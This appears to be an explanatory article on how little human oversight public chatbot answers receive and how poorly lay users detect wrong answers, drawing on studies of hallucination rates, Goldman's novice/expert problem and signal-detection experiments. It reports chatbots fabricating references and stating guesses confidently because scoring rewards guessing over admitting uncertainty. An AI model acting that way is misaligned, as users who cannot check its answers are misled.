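# Human oversight of public chatbots and lay users' ability to detect errors

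## What oversight does a public chatbot's answer receive?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can give a fitting reply to almost anything a person types. Airlines, shops, health services and government offices also run chatbots to answer questions about refunds, appointments or benefits. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than one billion people now use ChatGPT, and the largest category of use outside work is "asking", meaning requests for information or clarification.

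Human oversight of a public chatbot means that someone other than the user can notice a bad answer and do something about it. For almost every answer, there is no such person when the user reads it. The user is then the only one who can catch an error, and is often a lay user, meaning someone with no professional training in the subject. A surgeon who asks about tenancy law is a lay user. An error here is a statement or recommendation that is false, unsupported or unsafe to follow, including one that leaves out something important to safety. Researchers use *hallucination* for plausible model output that neither the model's sources nor the facts support.

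Some answers are easier to check than others. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted about a million messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use. They give a question about Boston Marathon qualifying times as an example of information seeking, and anyone can look those times up. A training plan tailored to one runner's goals and fitness counts as practical guidance, and there is no official page to check it against.

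### The path of a message

Suppose a woman whose passport expires in four months asks a chatbot whether she can use it for a vacation abroad. She can't, because the country she plans to visit requires six months' validity on arrival, but the chatbot tells her that the passport only has to last until she flies home.

Her question first goes through automated input checks. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the kinds of tools the company uses: classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. Providers differ in which tools they run before a message reaches the model and which they run later. A question about passports contains nothing these tools are designed to flag.

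The model then writes an answer, sometimes after a web search. People shaped this step earlier, in general terms, when they chose training data, rated sample answers and wrote the standing instructions sent to the model with every query. None of them sees this woman's question. Automated checks may scan the answer as the model produces it, and can stop it or replace it with a refusal. The text appears on her screen within seconds.

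Any oversight after a chatbot has answered usually begins when an automated system or a user flags the conversation for possible review. OpenAI writes that its team "may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions". The company's list of actions includes closing or limiting accounts, warning users about violations, blocking the sharing of content and removing forum posts. These all deal with material that breaks the rules, and the list does not include sending a correction to someone who received a false answer.

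A person could enter this path at three points:

- **Review before delivery:** a person approves or corrects the answer before the user sees it.
- **Live monitoring:** a person watches the conversation as it happens and has the power to interrupt, correct or take over.
- **Review afterwards:** a person reads all or part of the conversation once the answer has reached the user.

When a user asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini an ordinary question, no one reviews the answer before it is delivered or monitors the conversation live. A member of the provider's team may review the conversation afterwards if something flags it.

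No qualified person checks the chatbot's answer to the passport question before the user reads it. By contrast, when a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, a doctor reads each draft, edits or discards it, and sends the final reply. The doctor knows the field, can open the patient's record and is accountable for what goes out. Clinicians' approval can fail too, but it gives a qualified person a chance to catch an error, such as a wrong dose, before it reaches the patient.

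In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on chatbots that speak for an organization, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make a related distinction between measures that act on the answer before the user sees it and measures that try to change what the user does with it. The first group includes human review and retrieval, in which the system looks up passages in a trusted collection and bases its answer on them. The second includes disclaimers, labels and source citations, which leave the answer as it is. Where nobody reads the answer before the user does, much of the remaining protection comes from this second group.

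### What it would take to read everything

A provider could in principle hire people to read every answer before it goes out. If it handled a billion messages a day and each took 30 seconds to read, that would be about 8.3 million hours of reading a day, enough to occupy roughly a million people on eight-hour shifts.

The real volume is higher. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI reported more than 3 billion a day across all plans, including business and school plans, according to Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users—and OpenAI Hits $12B in Revenue*.

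| Messages a day | Hours of reading at 30 seconds each | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (round number) | 8.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 2.627 billion (consumer plans, June 2025) | 21.9 million | 2.7 million |
| 3 billion (all plans, August 2025) | 25 million | 3.1 million |

These figures count the people working on any one day. If each works five days out of seven, the last row becomes about 4.4 million employees for one company's chatbot. The volumes are more than a year old and probably too low by now. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

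Assuming thirty seconds is generous to the provider, because that is enough time to skim a few paragraphs but far too little to find out whether a country has changed its entry rules. A reviewer who doesn't already know the rule is in much the same position as the woman with the passport, so full review would need enough people with the right expertise.

Sampling would require far fewer reviewers. At 3 billion messages a day, about 31,000 reviewers could read one answer in a hundred. A provider could learn a good deal about which mistakes its chatbot repeats, but this would not help most of the users who received them. Privacy is also a reason not to read more answers, since people discuss medical and family matters in these conversations. To protect privacy in their own research, Chatterji and colleagues used software to remove personal details and language models to categorize the messages,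 and no member of the team saw any messages.

### Why a wrong fact raises no flag

Software can and does examine conversations at this scale, but the difficulty is in what it looks for. The system card for GPT-5.6, the document in which OpenAI describes the model's safety tests, reports results for categories of disallowed content. OpenAI built those tests from difficult cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, so the failure rates don't show how often the model fails in average traffic. In an August 2026 update, OpenAI said it continues to monitor the same categories after launch.

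A classifier can often recognize instructions for violence from the wording alone, but wording doesn't reveal factual errors. "Your passport must be valid for your stay" and "your passport must be valid for six months" are equally harmless sentences, and which one is correct depends on a particular country's current rule. To tell which is correct, a check would need access to that rule and a way to judge which of several web pages is up to date.

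Providers could run a second model as a fact-checker, but this would add cost and delay, and the second model might repeat the first one's mistake. Other methods need no outside source. Blanchard and colleagues point to semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Wide disagreement suggests that the model is guessing. But a model that has learned an outdated rule may give it every time, in which case the answers would agree and the method would miss the error.

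User reports aren't a reliable check on accuracy either. The reporting channel that OpenAI describes is for violations of its terms and policies. Even a channel for factual mistakes would depend on someone noticing them, which lay users may be unable to do. Whether a conversation is flagged therefore doesn't show whether it is accurate, and a false answer about passports, tax or medication can pass every check.

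### How often current chatbots are wrong

A chatbot's measured error rate depends on the model, whether it can search the web, the questions asked, and how strict the graders are.

The figures closest to everyday use come from OpenAI, though they date from 2025. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of answers in real traffic, with web browsing switched on, that had at least one major incorrect claim: 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking, 11.6% for gpt-5-main, 20.6% for the older GPT-4o and 22.0% for o3. A much smaller study, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), examined 50 conversations, found factual claims in 12 of the answers, and found at least one error in 9 of those 12. Most of the errors were plausible and many were small, such as a number slightly off or an invented book title under a real author's name. Twelve answers are too few to support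 a percentage. The study is more useful for showing that many conversations contain little to fact-check, since most of these people had asked for recommendations, emotional support or opinions.

Chatbots' answers about health have received the most attention. In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues gave five chatbots 50 prompts each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and another 19.6% highly problematic, according to Hedrih's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (2026). The chatbots refused only two of the 250 prompts and consistently sounded confident. Their answers on vaccines and cancer were the best, but about a quarter of those were still problematic, according to beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even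 though they sound convincing* (2026).

However, the audit covered Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, all from 2024 or earlier. The researchers also chose topics prone to misinformation and worded their prompts to push the models toward bad advice. "Half of AI health answers are wrong" is therefore a poor summary of today's chatbots. The result shows how those older models responded to such prompts, which is useful to know because people who already believe a health myth tend to ask leading questions.

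Newer models do better on the medical tests of 2026, with large differences between products:

- **Wrist injuries:** *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about one type of injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accounted for four of the eight, out of 11 answers apiece. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. No answer met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.
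- **Stroke care:** *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counted no hallucinations and no critical mistakes for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.7 in June 2026, and one hallucination for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In October 2025 GPT-5 had produced two hallucinations and a critical mistake, and o3 nine hallucinations.

Both tests are narrow, and a chatbot that makes no errors on 11 questions about wrists could still make a fair number elsewhere. Chatbots seem to have more trouble with rules that change over time. *AusClinBench* (2026) put questions about current Australian clinical policy to ten models in July 2026. With live web search, the models answered between 84% and 95% of the questions correctly. The benchmark also classified 153 wrong answers that models gave when they had no policy text to consult. Two thirds gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22% gave another country's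 rule, and only 12% gave a value that matched no rule anywhere. Most of these wrong answers were therefore real rules that applied in another country or at an earlier time, like the answer about the passport.

Chatbots still fail at some simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture. On a single attempt, the five best models got between 2% and 4% of the prompts wrong. These rates overstate the problem, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The human raters missed about 9% of the original questions. The researchers also grouped the prompts in families of four close variants and measured how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each. The same five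 models averaged 85.8%, which is more troubling because a user who has seen a chatbot handle a question correctly can't be sure that it will handle a slightly different wording.

A careful user will often start checking an answer with its references, but chatbots sometimes fabricate references or give no specific ones. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that, on questions about the skin disease rosacea, between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

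Chatbots state errors without hedging partly because of how developers score their models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Developers can change this behavior. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer 52% of the time, compared with 1% for the older o4-mini.

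Current chatbots are right most of the time, and the best are right nearly all of the time on some subjects. But even if only one answer in a hundred contained an error, 3 billion messages a day would produce 30 million faulty answers, nearly all of which only the user would ever read.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

A user handles a faulty answer in three separate steps, and Blanchard and colleagues complain that existing studies often conflate them. *Skepticism* means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. *Verification* means checking it against at least one other source. *Reliance* means letting the answer affect a decision.

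The woman with the passport may become skeptical in two ways, which Blanchard and colleagues call output-based and category-based skepticism. Her skepticism is output-based if something in the answer seems odd to her, perhaps because she remembers a friend whom an airline turned away at the gate. It is category-based if she doubts the answer, even though it reads perfectly well, because she knows that entry rules are the sort of thing chatbots get wrong.

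If she decides to check, she has several options. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed chatbot users on how often they look for more information online, review the chatbot's sources, compare several chatbots, see what others have written, talk to a friend or relative, talk to an expert, or ask the chatbot for a confidence rating. These options vary greatly in value. Asking the same chatbot how sure it is brings in no other source, so it hardly counts as verification in the sense above. A second chatbot may have learned the same outdated rule.

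Verification can also fail when the user acts sensibly. She might land on an old travel blog that repeats the chatbot's mistake. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable reference works sometimes repeat, so anyone who looks one up will find it confirmed. For this reason, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted verification from successful verification. Reading the current rule on the embassy's website would count as successful.

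Neither step determines whether she relies on the answer. She may have doubts and book anyway because the cheap fare ends tonight. She may renew her passport to be safe without checking anything, and so avoid the error without learning there was one. Or she may never think to check, and discover the error at the airport.

Most experiments record only the end of this sequence. All 18 studies in a table compiled by Blanchard and colleagues examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. A study that records only the final decision can't distinguish a person who never doubted the answer from one who doubted it, checked, and found an outdated page. A warning might have helped the first person, but the second had already checked and needed a better source.

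## Can people judge an answer they could not have given themselves?

Nothing in the chatbot's answer about the passport looked wrong. There is a simple argument that users will often be in this position:

1. People ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.
2. To judge whether its answer is correct, they would need the knowledge they lack.
3. Other signs of quality, such as fluency, confidence and detail, can accompany false answers as well as true ones.
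4. So people can't reliably judge an answer from the answer alone.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) traces this question to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The argument works well for some questions and badly for others, because each premise is only partly true.

### How much the user doesn't know

Many users know a good deal about what they ask. Someone who wants help with a cover letter knows her career and will notice if the draft includes a job she never had. A traveler who doesn't know a country's entry rules still knows when her passport expires, and would catch an answer that got the date wrong.

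The philosopher Hardwig (1985) explains in *Epistemic Dependence* that ignorance also comes in degrees. A layperson may not have looked into a question, or may be unable to. She may also be unable to assess the evidence an expert shows her, or even to understand that evidence. Hardwig says his own ignorance varies by subject. He can follow studies of how mass media affect voters but can't judge their methods, and he can't read the mathematics behind relativity at all.

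The woman with the passport question simply hadn't looked up the answer, and ten minutes on the embassy's website would have told her all she needed to know. A patient who asks whether a clinical trial supports a new treatment may need years of training to judge the reply. The first premise applies to both people, but the argument is much more worrying in the patient's case.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

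The second premise assumes that judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Often it takes less. A cook who could never have devised a recipe can taste the result. A tenant who could not have found the relevant section of a housing law can look up the section that a chatbot quotes and see whether the words are there. (That check has limits. The quotation may be accurate while another section makes an exception for the tenant's case.)

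Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* for a novice who can't tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* for one who can. The same statement can change from one to the other. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Most people today can't assess it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up.

A layperson can come to understand a spreadsheet formula within a minute. Suppose a shop owner wants the total of her March sales but doesn't know how to write the formula. The chatbot gives her one that adds up every sale dated on or after March 1 and *before* March 31. The formula runs without an error message and returns a believable number, but it leaves out sales from March 31.

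She can catch this mistake without learning any formulas. She makes a small copy of the sheet with four March sales of $10, $20, $30 and $40, and one sale in April. The March total should be $100. If she has dated the $40 sale March 31, the formula returns $60 and she knows something is wrong. If all four sales fall in the middle of the month, it returns $100 and she misses the mistake. To catch it, she needs to know the right total and to think of testing sales on the first and last days of the month.

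People also check what they hear against what they already believe. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. It compares this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still pay some attention to where they are going. We are vigilant about both the source and the content of what we hear. As an example of checking content, if you think Gil is a doctor and a friend tells you that he is 22, you notice a conflict because you know how long medical training takes.

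This kind of check requires no expertise in the subject, but the user must already hold some relevant belief that the new claim could contradict, and a novice has few of those. It can also mislead, because a user who believes a health myth will think that a false answer repeating the myth sounds right and that a correct answer sounds wrong.

### Answers that users can't judge even afterwards

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot tells him that a few days will be fine if he takes it with food. But combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, and doctors generally advise against it.

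None of his existing beliefs clash with this answer. If he has heard that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, the advice about food will make the answer more convincing. He can't safely test it, and following it would teach him very little, because most people who take both drugs for a few days don't have a serious bleed. If such bad advice harmed one person in a hundred, the other 99 would remember it as good advice. If he does bleed, he may never suspect the ibuprofen, because warfarin can cause bleeding on its own.

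Economists call goods and services like this *credence goods*. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), adding it to an existing classification. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter illustrate the categories with everyday purchases in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers know what they are getting with an ordinary good, such as petrol. They have to inspect a search good, such as clothes, before buying it, and they find out about an experience good, such as wine, by drinking it. With a credence good, such as a car repair, they may not know whether they got what they needed even after using it. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) gives medical and legal advice as classic examples.

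The outcome, good or bad, doesn't prove whether the expert was right. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early. A toothache doesn't show that the dentist neglected anything at the last visit.

Some evidence suggests that customers with more knowledge are treated differently. In their review *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier than other people or more reluctant to have surgery, so their ability to judge a recommendation may not explain the whole gap.

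Most of this research is about sellers who cheat, whereas a chatbot's mistake about warfarin may profit no one. But the customer's difficulty is the same in both cases, and some of the remedies also apply to chatbots. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with the familiar advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car, which gives the customer something to inspect. For the man on warfarin, the nearest equivalent is the official leaflet that comes with the drug, which he can read for himself.

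### What fluency, confidence and detail are worth

The third premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion. A confident tone could be useful evidence that an answer is true even if some false answers have it. How useful it is depends on how much more common it is among true answers than among false ones.

Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times in 100 and 95% of its correct answers sound confident. If 95% of its false answers also sound confident, a confident answer has a 90% chance of being right, the same as any other answer, so the tone doesn't help the user judge it. If only half of the false answers sounded confident, that chance would rise to about 94.5%. About half of the hesitant answers would then be false, so hesitation would be a useful warning.

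Fluency is probably almost useless for judging whether a chatbot's answer is correct, because a language model writes fluently about almost everything. Detail is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be from a person. Someone who makes up a court case has to think of the names, the date and the ruling, and keep them consistent, while a language model can produce an invented case as easily as a real one. Confidence could be more informative, but only if developers get their models to hedge more when the models are more likely to be wrong.

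People may judge an answer by its surface features. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had human evaluators assess chatbot answers over three rounds. The evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and they found well-written answers with plausible citations credible despite their errors. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the study can't show how much of this was due to fluency. Controlled experiments are better evidence on that point.

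### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The conclusion concerns only what a user can judge "from the answer alone". A user who can't assess a claim may still be able to assess its source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman, also describes a choice between assessing the claim and assessing its source, and agrees that settling the issue oneself is "extremely unpromising" for a novice.

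Goldman imagines a novice who has heard two experts disagree and wants to know which one to believe. There are five kinds of evidence that might help:

1. the arguments that the experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
4. evidence of the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' past record

A chatbot user usually starts with a single answer, which is harder to judge because no conflicting answer alerts her that it might be wrong.

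A chatbot will give arguments for its answer whenever a user asks. A user who can follow the premises and see that they support the conclusion has a direct reason to believe it. The man on warfarin can't do this because he couldn't assess premises about clotting and the stomach lining. Goldman suggests that a novice like him can instead compare how two experts argue. If one keeps answering the other's objections and the other never manages to reply, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest mastery, but Goldman calls them "problematic" signs because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot can reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not its original answer was right.

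A user can easily get agreement with a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again or trying another one. The value of that agreement depends on whether the second source would have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if each follower is as reliable as the guru, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. A follower who agrees only some of the time also adds no evidence if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right.

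Suppose the first answer has a 90% chance of being right, and a second source has a chance *a* of giving the same answer if the first is right and a chance *b* if the first is wrong. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is 0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*).

| Second source | Agrees if the first answer is right (*a*) | Agrees if the first answer is wrong (*b*) | Chance that the shared answer is right |
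|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first source's mistakes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shares about half of its mistakes | 90% | 50% | 94% |
| Rarely makes the same mistake | 90% | 10% | 99% |

These percentages are only illustrations. A user cannot know *b* for two particular chatbots, but it may be high because developers train their models on much of the same text. An official leaflet or a pharmacist is a more independent source. Disagreement between answers is more useful than agreement, because if a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to the same question, even a user with no knowledge of the subject can see that at least one is wrong.

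A pharmacist's **credentials** include a license backed by examiners who knew the field. The closest equivalents for a chatbot are benchmark scores and published tests by researchers. These are often better evidence than a user's own impression, but they apply to a particular model and set of questions, and many users don't know which model they are talking to.

Information about **interests** is often easier to get than the other kinds. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Similarly, a customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund can keep in mind that the airline runs it. Knowing about interests helps much less with ordinary mistakes. Nobody stood to gain when the chatbot got the passport rule wrong, so a user looking for a motive would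 have found none.

Sperber and colleagues make a related distinction between an informant's competence and benevolence. They think the main danger in human communication is deception, and Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that people are honest largely because their listeners are on guard. A chatbot user mostly needs to guard against incompetence, and catching one mistake does little to protect the next person who asks the same question.

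Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can see that one mechanic's repairs keep working. There are so many possible repairs that the mechanic is unlikely to be getting them right by luck. Chatbot users also see how a chatbot's past answers turned out, which can give them good grounds for trusting it on questions where mistakes become apparent.

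A user's record of a chatbot's accuracy includes only the mistakes she found out about. Suppose she has asked 100 questions. Forty were on subjects such as spreadsheet formulas and recipes, where a wrong answer would have been obvious, and two of those answers were wrong. The other 60 were about drugs, tax and law, and she never learned of any mistake. She may feel that the chatbot has been right 98 times out of 100, but she has evidence about only 40 answers. Its accuracy on spreadsheet formulas is little evidence that it will be accurate about what is safe to take with warfarin.

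### When it is reasonable to defer

Being unable to judge an answer isn't in itself a reason to ignore it. Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without knowing what those reasons are. Anyone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs.

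Hardwig wrote about human experts and tied expertise to sustained inquiry, so whether a language model qualifies as an expert is debatable. He also held that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who actually has the evidence. If a chatbot passes on a correct rule from an embassy, the chain ends with the officials who know the rule, but if it makes up a rule, there is nobody at the end of the chain, and the user can't tell the difference.

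Still, a chatbot's reliability alone can be reason enough to defer to it. Imagine a chatbot that answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions correctly, and a user whose own guesses are right 60% of the time. If she accepts all its answers, she will be wrong five times. Suppose instead that she replaces ten of its answers with her own guesses, and is no better than chance at picking out the bad ones. On average, 9.5 of those ten answers were right, but only six of her guesses will be, so she ends up with 8.5 wrong answers instead of five. On these numbers, a user who can't tell good answers from bad should not overrule the chatbot with guesses.

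But she can't know from the 95% figure which five answers are wrong. For her, every answer has the same 5% chance of error until she learns something that separates one from another. To do better than the average, she needs what researchers call *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. Doubting or trusting every answer a little more doesn't help her find the five.

Whether a 5% chance of error is acceptable depends on what happens if the answer is wrong. It is fine for a question about an old film, but it is a good reason to ask someone else about a drug that can cause internal bleeding, particularly when calling a pharmacist is free.

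Hardwig wouldn't describe that call as thinking for oneself. He says that when we check one expert by asking another, we have only "extended and refined" our reliance on experts. He even argues that a patient who faces conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and then diagnose himself. This is rather strict, since reading an official leaflet can be a good way to catch a mistake. Still, his view makes verification seem less daunting. To check the chatbot's answer, the man on warfarin has to know that a pharmacist is a better source and recognize that his question is worth asking one, but he doesn't have to learn pharmacology.

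## How often do lay users notice a wrong answer?

To find out whether people notice errors, researchers show them a mix of right and wrong answers and record which ones they doubt. The right answers matter as much as the wrong ones, because someone could catch every error by doubting every answer without reading any of them.

Suppose a user doubts 40% of the wrong answers she gets and 25% of the right ones. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, she doubts four wrong answers and about 22 right ones, so only about 15% of her doubts are justified. She accepts the other 73 or so, and six of those are wrong. Her doubts reduce the share of errors among the answers she accepts from 10% to about 8%.

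Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates her ability to tell wrong answers from right ones from her general tendency to doubt. It assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion, and that she doubts an answer whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. Her sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong answers arouse and the average that right answers arouse, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists call this d′ ("d-prime"):

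d′ = z(share of wrong answers doubted) − z(share of right answers doubted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For this user, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(25%) is −0.67, so d′ is about 0.42. A d′ of zero means she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. With a d′ of 0.42, she would pick out the wrong answer about 62% of the time if she saw it beside a right one, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

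| User | Wrong answers doubted (of 10) | Right answers doubted (of 90) | Doubts that are justified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 4 | 22.5 | 15% | 0.42 |
| More suspicious, no better at judging | 7 | 49 | 13% | 0.42 |
| Better at judging | 7 | 22.5 | 24% | 1.20 |
| Doubts 40% of answers at random | 4 | 36 | 10% | 0 |

The more suspicious user catches seven errors instead of four, but she also doubts more than half the right answers. A study that counted only the errors she caught would make general distrust look like good judgment. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, written with nuclear power plants in mind, warns that people may use an unreliable model or refuse to use a reliable one.

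The share of justified doubts also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If two answers in 100 were wrong, the first user's d′ would still be 0.42, but only about 3% of her doubts would be justified. As chatbots become more accurate, a user who keeps checking as often as before will find errors in a smaller share of her checks.

### Medical answers that doctors had graded

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024, later published in *NEJM AI*). Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the researchers used the grades to place 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

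They then ran three experiments with 100 people each. In the second, 96 participants passed the screening, and each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. Participants called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They therefore doubted 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers, a smaller share than for the doctors' answers.

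This may be partly because the doctors' answers were harder to follow. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix his subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3's reply is cautious and easy to read, and a lay reader has no way to tell that it misses the cause.

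Participants also said they were about as likely to follow low-accuracy advice (3.85 out of 5) as high-accuracy advice (4.00), and the difference was not statistically significant.

The study probably makes lay people look somewhat worse at spotting errors than they are. An answer counted as low-accuracy if most of the physicians graded it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were debatable rather than false. A participant who accepted one had not necessarily missed an error. The participants were also imagining someone else's illness. GPT-3 is now several generations old, but that affects how often a chatbot gives poor advice more than whether a lay reader can recognize it.

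A much smaller study gives a misleading detection figure. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong (2025) asked 15 young people with backgrounds in computing to judge 30 ChatGPT-3.5 answers about Alzheimer's disease, two of which were wrong. They write in the introduction that participants identified about 70% of the incorrect answers, but in their results, 70% is the share of correct answers that participants accepted. Only three of the 15 rejected the false claim that people have in rare cases recovered from Alzheimer's, and nobody rejected the false claim that tremor is common in the disease.

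Many of the others were unsure. If "I'm not sure" counts as doubt, participants doubted half of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. When they saw Google results next to each answer, they doubted about 27% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones, so the search results seem to have made them more accepting of both. Two wrong answers are far too few to draw conclusions from, but participants did better the more links they opened.

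### A quiz with a chatbot that was wrong 30% of the time

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave 196 students a multiple-choice quiz of 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics, history and geography. Some students had help from a simulated chatbot that was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine. When asked who designed Hearst Castle, the chatbot either named the real architect, Julia Morgan, or made up a story about a struggling Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. The chatbot's false answer was always one of the four options.

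Students scored 39% without the chatbot. With it, they scored 68% if it wrote in its usual neutral tone and 69% if it used polite phrases such as "with respect". The chatbot was right on 70% of the questions, so a student who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. The students' own judgment added nothing to their scores, even though they learned after each question whether they had been right and so had plenty of evidence that the chatbot made mistakes.

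Pak and colleagues report that students using the neutral chatbot chose its correct answers at a rate of 64% and its false ones at a rate of 25%. These figures make much more sense as shares of all 30 questions, where the highest possible values are 70% and 30%, than as shares of the 21 correct and nine false answers. In the second case, students who rejected a false answer would have needed to get practically every one of those questions right to reach a score of 68%, which is hard to believe when students without help scored 39%. On the first reading, students accepted about 91% of the neutral chatbot's correct answers and 83% of its false ones. With the polite chatbot, they accepted about 89% and 67%.

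The paper measures students' sensitivity, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, with A′, which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect judgment. It reports 0.79 for the neutral chatbot and 0.80 for the polite one. Recalculating from the corrected shares lowers these to roughly 0.64 and 0.73, so students were worse at this than the paper suggests and politeness made more of a difference.

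The politeness result needs replication. The researchers had another chatbot rewrite the answers to make them polite, and the polite version of the Fabbroni story ended with the claim that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". A student could easily have taken that as a hint that the story was doubtful.

### Omissions, contradictions and invented details

People notice some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one example each of an AI model judging a social situation. Participants saw a picture, a short description, the model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. For some participants, the researchers had altered sound reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inserting a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

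Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the cases that had none.

Omissions hardly affected how much people agreed with the verdict either. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 4.21 when the reasoning was sound, 4.00 when a step was missing, 3.52 when there was a contradiction and 3.38 when there was an invented detail. This is worrying because omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six models.

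The researchers also varied the tone, with words such as "possibly" in some versions and "definitely" in others. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by nearly 40%. It had no measurable effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a survey about trust would not have detected the drop in error reporting.

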